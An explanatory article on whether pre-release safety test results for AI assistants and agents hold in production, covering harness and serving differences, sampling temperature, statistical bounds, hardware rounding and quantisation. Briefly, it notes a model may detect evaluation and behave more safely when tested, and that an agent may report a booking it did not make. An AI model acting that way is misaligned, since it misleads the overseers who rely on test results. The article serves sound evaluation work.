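# Whether test evidence about an AI system holds in production

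## Test evidence, production claims and the argument between them

Developers test AI systems before release and use the results to make claims about how the systems will behave once people rely on them. A test environment is any setting, other than real use, in which someone examines a system. Production is the system as its users meet it, with its real load, data and connections. A test result transfers if it also holds in production, within a stated margin. A result can fail to transfer for mundane reasons, such as a different server, a different set of instructions, or a setting that the testers left at its default.

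Suppose a company's staff send its chat assistant 500 harmful requests before launch, and the assistant refuses all of them. The company then tells its customers that the assistant will refuse harmful requests in production. The test supports that claim only if several things are true. Customers must use the same assistant that the staff tested, with the same settings or with differences that don't affect refusals. The 500 requests must resemble the harmful requests that real people will send. The staff must have judged refusals by the same standard a customer would. And 500 refusals must be enough evidence for a claim as strong as "will refuse".

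### One request, from the keyboard to the reply

An assistant in this sense has several parts, one of which is the model. The core of the model is its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A modern language model has billions of them. A model revision is one exact set of weights, and a single product name can cover several revisions over time.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to type out several pages of a copyrighted novel. The message first reaches the harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which the model acts. The harness combines the message with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. It may also search a knowledge corpus, the documents the system can consult while answering, and add the passages it finds. Some services put safeguards at this point, such as a filter that blocks certain requests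 before they reach the model.

A test can leave out parts of the production system, such as its system prompt. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, publishes some results in two settings: the bare model, which developers reach through a programming interface (API), and the company's chat product, claude.ai, which adds a system prompt. In one test, a simulated user tries over several messages to make Claude break the company's rules on elections. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of these conversations on the API and 87% on claude.ai. On a test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5 instead scored higher on claude.ai (95.7%) than on the API (86.2%). Both gaps had nearly closed in the newer models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of election conversations, so chance may account for part of the six-point gap. Even so,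 no single fixed adjustment to the API scores would have given the claude.ai scores.

The assembled text then goes to the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. In a large service, a router sends each request to one of many servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this stage in unusual detail. Claude ran on three hardware platforms, and on 5 August 2025 a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first the error affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than the average suggests. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, which it attributes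 partly to the fact that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

On the server, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits. The stack converts them into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Temperature sets how random the draw is. The stack divides each logit z by the temperature T before the conversion, so that the probability of token i is

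pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the request about the novel has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" and "Chapter", and the logit for "Sorry" is higher by 2. At temperature 1, the odds of "Sorry" are e² to 1, a probability of about 88%. At temperature 0.5, they are e⁴ to 1, or about 98%. At temperature 0, the stack by convention always takes the highest-scoring token. A team that tested this assistant at temperature 0 and shipped it at temperature 1 would see a refusal in every test, but the released product would start typing out the novel about one time in eight.

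Real models vary in much this way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each. A second model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 configurations. Copyright requests were the least stable category. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies had become less coherent. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic on the processors and inconsistency in the labelling model. The four models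 have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large hosted models.

The stack turns the chosen tokens into text and must work out whether that text is a reply or a tool call, which is an instruction to run a search, open a page or execute code. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result and sends everything back to the model for another round. The tool may reach the outside world through proxies, filters and name servers, and a time limit may end the loop early. A final safeguard may screen the reply before the user gets it. Anthropic tells its developers that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Tests through the direct API alone therefore mischaracterise the safety of models that companies deploy as agents, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) concludes.

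### The four correspondences

Safety engineers set out reasoning of this kind in an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. The claims are what must hold for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed of it, and the argument is the reasoning for why evidence from one set of conditions supports a claim about the system in use. The company with the chat assistant has a claim (the sentence to its customers) and some evidence (500 refusals), but it has left its customers to supply the argument.

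Richard and colleagues also say that the argument has to cover the item tested, the test conditions, the sampled points and the measures used. Test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that each of these corresponds to real use.

The system a company tests can differ from the one it releases, even when both have the same name. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all the evaluations it reported on a near-final checkpoint, an earlier save of the weights than the one it released, and that its API adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters. A near-final checkpoint may well behave like the final one, but that assumption needs evidence, and repeating the old test provides only weak evidence. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) reports experiments that altered one component of a system, such as the system prompt, while preserving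 the outputs that the evaluation checks. Language models acting as judges accepted more of the outputs from the altered systems than simple rule-based scoring did, and a check on the identity of the components accepted none. The company therefore needs a record of which components are running as well as how they behaved.

Conditions include the temperature, server load, time limits, safeguards and anything that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even subtle mismatches with production can make a model aware that it is under evaluation. If the model refuses more readily when it detects a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than the rate users see.

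Testers choose which requests to sample and how many times to run each. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI used conversations representative of challenging examples from production data. This brings the test closer to the hard part of real traffic, so its score cannot be used as the failure rate for ordinary conversations.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that switching between multiple-choice and free-text answers can reverse the ranking of models on safety, and people who chat with an assistant receive free text. With agents, the usual mistake is to grade what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the test should measure whether the reservation exists in the database.

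It is harder to say how badly current practice handles these problems. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that the methods make about the thing under test. Two of these are that a component's tested behaviour remains a reliable guide once the component is part of a larger system, and that evidence stays current until someone declares a change. They argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions, and that this damages the argument from the evidence to the claims even when both look intact. They inferred this from public documents and ran no experiments, so their work is a reason to inspect the argument in each case, but it doesn't measure how often the argument fails.

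An honest report of a test that poorly matches deployment states the mismatch or narrows the claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks that each result state how closely the test matched the deployment in tools, data, permissions, response times and failure conditions, and uses the term "transfer uncertainty" for the doubt that arises when they differ. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the top claim of an assurance case specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools and the operating domain. The company could make a less impressive claim that its test supports, namely that a named revision, with a named system prompt and at temperature 0, refused 500 listed requests in single-message English conversations.

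### Capability, frequency and impossibility

The evidence a claim needs also depends on its form. "The model can write working malware" is a claim about capability. "The service complies with fewer than one harmful request in a thousand" is a claim about a rate, and "the assistant cannot reveal a customer's password" is a claim of impossibility. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much one test result should change our confidence in such claims.

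One reproduced example is strong evidence that a model has a capability. Kaur puts the weight of that evidence at 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would have produced the finding falsely. Tests that find no harm are almost no evidence that a model is incapable of it, because a model capable of rare harm will usually pass them too. Developers often deliberately remove safeguards when measuring capability. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 without the extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and sells the same model to the general public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. The results are good evidence about the weights, but anyone who read them as a description of the public service would overstate its risk.

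A failure that an attacker finds after a long search may be serious, but, as *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out, it does not estimate how common such failures are. A test that produces no harmful replies can be strong evidence about the rate. Suppose the harm rate is either a or b, where a is higher. After n independent trials without a harmful reply, the odds of the higher rate change by the factor ((1 − a)/(1 − b))ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate fall roughly fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. The company's 500 refusals are similarly useful for ruling out common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones.

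The arithmetic assumes that the correspondences between test and production hold. Kaur stresses that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the procedure that elicits the harm, the scoring rule and the sampling method. Running more trials will not help if they all use the wrong configuration.

Passing every test does not show that failure is impossible. Kaur calculates that 100,000 passive trials cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their methods succeed much more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones, but their results are still only evidence about a rate. A claim that something cannot happen needs support from the system's design. If the harness has no access to the password database, the assistant cannot reveal a password from it,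 whatever the model generates. That argument holds in production only if the production harness also lacks that access.

### The same request through different machinery

Test and production can differ in their inputs or in the environment that processes them. The inputs differ if, for example, a tester sends short English questions but real users paste in long documents. A difference in environment can stop a test result from holding in production even when the prompts are identical.

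*Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) gives a clear example of a test result that came from the serving software rather than the model. Tang and Zheng sent the same kind of tool request to small models through four common serving programs. Ollama rejected every such request for the Phi-3 and Gemma-3 models before the model ran. The test harness saved each rejection as an ordinary assistant message, so a simple count would have put the models' ability to call tools at 0%. llama.cpp ran the same weights without error. vLLM refused the request under its default settings, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as plain text. The study covers small models and one release of Ollama, with only eight runs per model in the main experiment, and Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models on that evidence. These limits do not change how a rejection by the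 serving program can be counted as a failure by the model.

In that case the fault made the models look worse than they were. In a safety test, the same fault would make them look safer than they are, because an agent whose tool calls never get through completes no harmful tasks.

Testers can narrow an input difference by collecting more realistic requests. For an environment difference, they have to run the test on the production stack or show that the mismatch doesn't affect the result. The two kinds of difference are harder to separate for agents, because an agent that searches the web gathers much of its own input as it runs. A blocked site or an outdated document collection changes what the model reads even when the user types the same words. Richard and colleagues note that testers can limit the scenario and the available tools but have less control over the exact content the tools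 return. A workable rule is to hold the user's request fixed and treat everything that happens to it afterwards as environment.

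## How to carry a failure rate from test to production

The company with the chat assistant has a failure rate from its tests and wants to know the rate its customers will experience. If customers send a different mix of requests than the tests used, the company can adjust the test rate with arithmetic. If the production system handles the same requests differently, the company has to take measurements in production.

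### Reweighting by request type

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, set out when researchers may carry a result from one population to another. In their main example, doctors run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the doctors can take the effect in each age group from the trial and average these effects using New York's age distribution. With an AI system, types of request take the place of age groups, and the transport formula becomes

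production failure rate = Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the failure rate in the test for requests of type i, and wᵢ is that type's share of production requests.

Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of short requests and 2% of long ones. The test set is 90% short requests, so the overall failure rate in testing is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. In production, only 60% of customers' requests are short, so the rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%. This is about three times the test rate, even though the assistant's failure rate on each type of request is the same.

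The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. A test of 3,000 requests with this mix contains only 300 long ones, and a 2% failure rate means six of them failed. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and the rate has four times as much weight in the production estimate as it had in the test. The production failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.8%. A tester who knows the production mix in advance can reduce this uncertainty by including more long requests. If a request type never appears in the test, it has no fᵢ, and the formula can't be used.

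The formula also assumes that the failure rate within each type is the same in both environments. Demographers have reweighted averages for over a century, usually without asking why this assumption should hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They show how the assumption can fail when the recorded variable is only a proxy. Suppose the doctors had recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it correlates with age, which does. New Yorkers at a given skill level may be much older than people in Los Angeles at the same level, and so respond differently.

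Length could be a proxy of this kind. Suppose pasted documents are the real cause of failure, and the assistant fails on 3.9% of requests that contain one and 0.1% of the rest. In the test, half the long requests and none of the short ones contained a document, which gives the 2% failure rate for long requests. If nine in ten long production requests contain a document, long requests fail 3.52% of the time, and the overall production rate is 1.47% rather than the reweighted 0.86%. But if customers are just wordier than the testers, and documents still appear in 5% of all requests, the production rate is still 0.29%, and the reweighted figure is about three times too high.

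The company's figures on length and failure would look the same in all these cases, so more data of the same kind would not help. The right correction depends on why production requests are longer. Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal diagram with an extra node for each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Reweighting is valid if none of those differences still affects the outcome among requests of the same type.

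### Bounding the effect of the environment

A difference in the serving stack directly affects the outcome. Suppose the production servers cut off part of every long input, and long requests now fail 5% of the time. The production failure rate is then 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%. Reweighting the test results could not have predicted this, because a weighted average of 0.1% and 2% cannot exceed 2%. For the simplest diagram of this kind, Pearl and Bareinboim take the answer from observations of the target population, without using the experiment.

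The company can still get some use from its test by sending the same prompts through both environments. A label flip occurs when the same prompt gets a different score in each, such as a refusal in the test and compliance in production. The discordance rate is the share of prompts whose label flips. Every prompt that fails in production either failed in the test too or flipped, so

production failure rate ≤ test failure rate + discordance rate.

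By the same reasoning, the production rate is at least the test rate minus the discordance rate, so the test can overstate the failure rate by at most the discordance rate.

The company doesn't know either rate on the right-hand side exactly, so it needs an upper limit for each. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a given complication. After n patients without one, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule follows from the chance of n clean results in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The company's 500 refusals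 therefore give an upper 95% limit of about 0.6% on its failure rate.

With no failures in 3,000 tests and no label flips in 3,000 pairs, each limit is about 0.1%, and the production failure rate is at most about 0.2%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, and the joint confidence is at least 90%. For 95% joint confidence, the company would calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule with about 3.7 and raises the bound to about 0.25%.

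If the company can afford to score 3,000 production replies, it should do that instead of using the paired bound, because 3,000 production replies with no failures are enough to put a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. The paired bound is useful when scoring is the main expense. A fixed scoring rule gives identical replies the same label, so software can compare the texts and a human grader only has to score the pairs that differ.

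Both samples must consist of requests like those in production. A comparison of short prompts gives no information about flips on long ones. The pairs must also pass through the servers that customers use. The routing error that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 at first affected only 0.8% of that model's requests, so a small comparison could easily have missed it.

Because outputs are sampled randomly, paired runs can get different labels even when the test and production environments are identical. If the assistant fails on a prompt with probability p in both environments, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If every prompt fails 1% of the time, the discordance rate is about 2%, and the bound allows a production failure rate of about 3% when the true rate is 1%. If one prompt in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the discordance rate is zero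 and the bound is exact.

Larsen tested small open models at temperature 1 and found that 12% to 24% of prompts changed label across five random seeds. That many changes make the bound too loose to support a claim about rare failures.

Testers can reduce the problem by using the same random draws in both environments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) used this method to compare different models and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The method should also work for one model in two environments, but the tester has to control the draws in both, which a hosted service may not allow. It also doesn't remove flips caused by batching or floating-point arithmetic. Alternatively, the tester can run the tests twice in the test environment and use the discordance rate between the two runs as a baseline.

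### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies with an unchanged set-up. They tested all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures on the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Each combination ran through the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. In one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B resolved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the issues with identical settings.

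Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. On one issue, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Everything an agent has written or read influences its next step, so a trivial difference in wording can change the outcome.

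A company that runs its agent once in each environment could therefore see a gap of several points even when the environments are equivalent. It needs repeated runs in both to compare the gap between the averages with the spread within each. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness, with a standard deviation of about one point at each setting. That 11-point gap is far too large to be noise, so a team that tested the model at temperature 0 would have badly underestimated its performance at temperature 1. Devstral-2, by contrast, averaged 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference well within its run-to-run variation.

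If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gap the company wants to detect, each environment needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For the median standard deviation in their experiments, 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a gap of two points takes 9 runs in each condition and a gap of one point takes 36.

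Small tests are noisier still. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds, with the largest on mathematics sets of only 30 or 40 problems. The company can't use any of these figures to predict how noisy a failure rate near zero will be. A low failure rate usually varies by fewer points between runs, but by more relative to its size.

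### "No significant difference" and the equivalence margin

Suppose 3 of 300 requests fail in the test and 6 of 300 fail in production. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two environments are equivalent. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from production being about one percentage point better to about three points worse. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) puts it, a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with too little data to detect a difference.

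To show equivalence, the company has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the true difference is smaller. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) uses two tests for this. The first must reject the hypothesis that production is worse by at least the margin, and the second must reject the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. A safety claim usually needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test.

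A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Four models scored significantly differently on the English and Korean puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin for equivalence.

The right margin depends on the claim. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed versions of coding models, uses a margin of 3 points, partly because moving to a larger model gained at least 5.2 points. A 3-point margin is reasonable for choosing a coding model, but it would be useless for a claim about rare harm.

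Suppose the company wants to claim that fewer than 0.5% of requests fail in production. Its 3,000 clean tests put the test failure rate below about 0.1%, so the environment can add at most 0.4 points. By the rule of three, 750 pairs without a label flip would be enough to show this. For a claim of 0.2%, the margin is only 0.1 points and the company needs 3,000 pairs. For a claim of 0.1%, there is no margin left, so no number of clean pairs would be enough unless the company also ran more tests.

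A team must fix the margin before it sees the data, or it could pick one that the result satisfies. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

Test and production can have the same failure rate even when different prompts fail. Suppose 40 prompts fail only in the test and 40 others fail only in production. The exact McNemar test, a common choice for paired labels, finds no difference because it compares only those two counts. But if the 40 production-only failures are all on long requests, customers who send more long requests than the testers did will see a higher failure rate.

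### Equal scores from different models

Two models with the same test score can also fail on different inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

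D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. The team also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

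Pixelation lowered the 50 classifiers' scores by different amounts, so a developer has to test the particular model that will go into production. If every classifier had lost the same number of points, the developer could have measured the loss on one and applied it to the rest.

Later results are more mixed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and consistent training does not guarantee consistent behaviour on unusual inputs.

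*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines when a better test score goes with better performance on shifted data. The two went together for image classifiers trained on clean labels. But when the labels were noisy and the classifiers had fitted the noise, those with better test scores did worse on shifted data. Stopping training before the classifiers fitted the noise preserved the usual relationship. A developer can't tell from the test score alone which case applies.

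Researchers have also been slow to check how random seeds affect results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers. More than half used seeds in potentially risky ways, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour an application needs if the ordinary test does not guarantee it. For the chat assistant, this means testing every new model on long requests and pasted documents, even when its overall score matches the old model's.

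## Numerical precision and hardware

The same model weights can give different answers on different machines. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so they round the result of each calculation, and the rounding depends on the hardware and software that run the model.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. Numerical precision is the number of bits a format uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, of which 23 store the mantissa. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has 10 mantissa bits and BF16 has 7. BF16 uses the other three bits for its exponent, so it covers a much wider range of sizes, but its neighbouring numbers are eight times as far apart as FP16's.

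Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose the assistant's logits in reply to the request for the novel are 20.05 for "Sorry" and 20.03 for "Chapter". In BF16 both round to 20.0, which erases the small difference in favour of refusing. At temperature 0 the software must then break the tie, for example by taking whichever token comes first in its vocabulary. In FP16, where the spacing is about 0.016, the logits round to different numbers and the software still picks "Sorry".

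Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. On a computer,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1,

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Even in a 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1e20 are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing. In the second calculation the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Mathematicians call addition associative because the grouping of the terms doesn't affect the sum, and floating-point addition lacks this property.

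*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with more ordinary numbers. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, but exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1 first. In FP32, both orders give the same answer, close to the true sum of 1.0043.

A language model's logits depend on many sums, each with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines the results. How it splits a sum can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips that share the model, and the batch, which is the group of requests processed together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites evidence that three generations of Nvidia chips also differ in how they carry out the basic step of matrix multiplication.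 Batch-invariant software, which gives identical output for a request regardless of what else is in its batch, can therefore still give different output on a different chip.

### From one token to a different answer

Most rounding errors are far too small to change the next token, but they matter when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers could diverge from there.

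If the chance of such a switch is q at every token, the chance of at least one switch in n tokens is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were, for example, 1 in 10,000, a 200-token reply would have a 2% chance of diverging and a 10,000-token reply a 63% chance. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are therefore much more likely to diverge than models that reply in a paragraph. The formula assumes q is the same at every token, although near-ties are more common in some places than others. It also counts harmless switches, such as "the" for "that".

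### The same weights on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these divergences affect test scores. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always at temperature 0. They tested all 12 combinations of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32) in each of the three number formats.

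The results below are for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. Each standard deviation is calculated across the 12 set-ups.

| Format | Spacing of numbers near 20 | Accuracy on AIME'24, standard deviation | Accuracy on MATH500, standard deviation | Answer length on AIME'24, average standard deviation | MATH500 problems with differing answers |
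|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.125 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 0.016 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% |
| FP32 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 | 5.8% |

The 9-point figure amounts to only about three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. It is about as large as the variation between random seeds that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found on sets this small. Changing the hardware at temperature 0, a setting that appears to turn randomness off, therefore had roughly the same effect as changing the seed. On the larger MATH500 set, scores varied by only about a point, although the text of almost every answer differed somewhere. For FP32, the paper's text gives the share of differing answers as 2.2% and its table gives 5.8%, but both are far below the shares for the 16-bit formats.

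The effect on output length could matter more in production. With a standard deviation of 9,000 tokens, the same problem can take several times as long on one set-up as on another, which affects cost and whether the model finishes within a time limit. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by only about 100 to 200 tokens on the same problems.

No simple correction converts a score from one set-up to another. Four L40S chips usually gave more variable token probabilities than two, but four A100 chips often gave less variable ones than two. The accuracy figures showed no clear pattern.

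Averaging over many random samples reduces the variation between set-ups. With 16 answers sampled per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the reasoning model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points, slightly below the FP32 figure. This suggests that rounding mainly added noise to the scores and did not consistently raise or lower them.

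For a single run at temperature 0, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32. It roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. This is good advice for researchers who want to reproduce each other's scores, but a company that runs its production service in BF16 and tests in FP32 gets a repeatable result for a configuration its customers never use. Repeated tests in BF16 would be noisier but would describe the real service.

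### Which decisions are sensitive

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910. They processed each of ten test questions 50 times alongside other questions, and compared the probabilities up to where the answers first diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

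Nearly all the variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the conversion to probabilities suppresses changes near 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a small change Δz in one token's logit changes its probability p by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)Δz.

If the logit rises by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. An assistant that is almost certain to refuse a request on one of these chips is therefore almost certain to refuse it on the others. Rounding matters for requests where the probability of refusal is near 50%, and testers can look for these using the token probabilities recorded in a single run.

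Fu and colleagues measured the variation within each of four hardware platforms and found almost the same amount in each. Two platforms could still vary equally around slightly different averages, so this doesn't show that the platforms agree with each other. Fu and colleagues also found that larger batches increased the variation, whereas Yuan and colleagues found the opposite when they compared set-ups with different hardware.

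The effect of a rounding error depends on temperature. If "Sorry" has a logit of 20.05 and a compliant alternative has 20.03, "Sorry" has a 50.5% chance at temperature 1, and rounding both logits to 20.0 lowers it to 50%. At temperature 0, the same rounding can change the model from always refusing to always complying. On near-ties, a test at temperature 0 is therefore more sensitive to the machine than a test with sampling, even though it looks more repeatable.

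### Stable averages and unstable items

An average score can stay the same while individual answers change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. They changed the precision, the GPU type and the batch size, among other settings. On three question-answering sets, average accuracy varied across precisions with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points, but individual answers changed. Asked what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, one model chose "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit format and "cold temperatures" in both 16-bit formats. The correct answer was heavier rainfall, so both choices were wrong and the change did not affect the accuracy score.

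Fang and colleagues also report "sample-level" standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5, but these measure the spread between questions within one configuration. A model that gets 73% of questions right has a standard deviation of about 0.44 even if its answers never change, so the changed answers are better evidence than these deviations.

Left-to-right models show the same pattern at the level of whole texts. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), a study of a method for speeding up generation, compared FP16 with BF16. Between 36% and 53% of the outputs differed, but the safety rates did not change. A company could reasonably keep using a refusal rate after a change like this if it checked the rate first. It could not promise that each of its 500 listed requests would get the same reply, because that depends on the precision and the hardware as well as the model revision.

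### Quantisation and refusal

In quantisation, a developer deliberately reduces the precision of a model's weights, storing them in fewer bits to save memory and time. For example, a model that needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, each group of 64 weights shares a scale, and the software rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If the levels run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.35.

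Ordinary rounding errors vary with the set-up and partly cancel over many runs. Quantisation changes the weights once, so the same errors affect every request. More tests of the original model can't show the effects of those errors.

Most studies find that 8-bit precision has little effect on overall rates. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit and BF16 versions of three small decision-making models on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, although about 950 to 1,240 answers per model became wrong and a similar number became right. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found no statistically significant change at 8 bits in how often small models refuse harmless requests. The largest change was 3.6 points.

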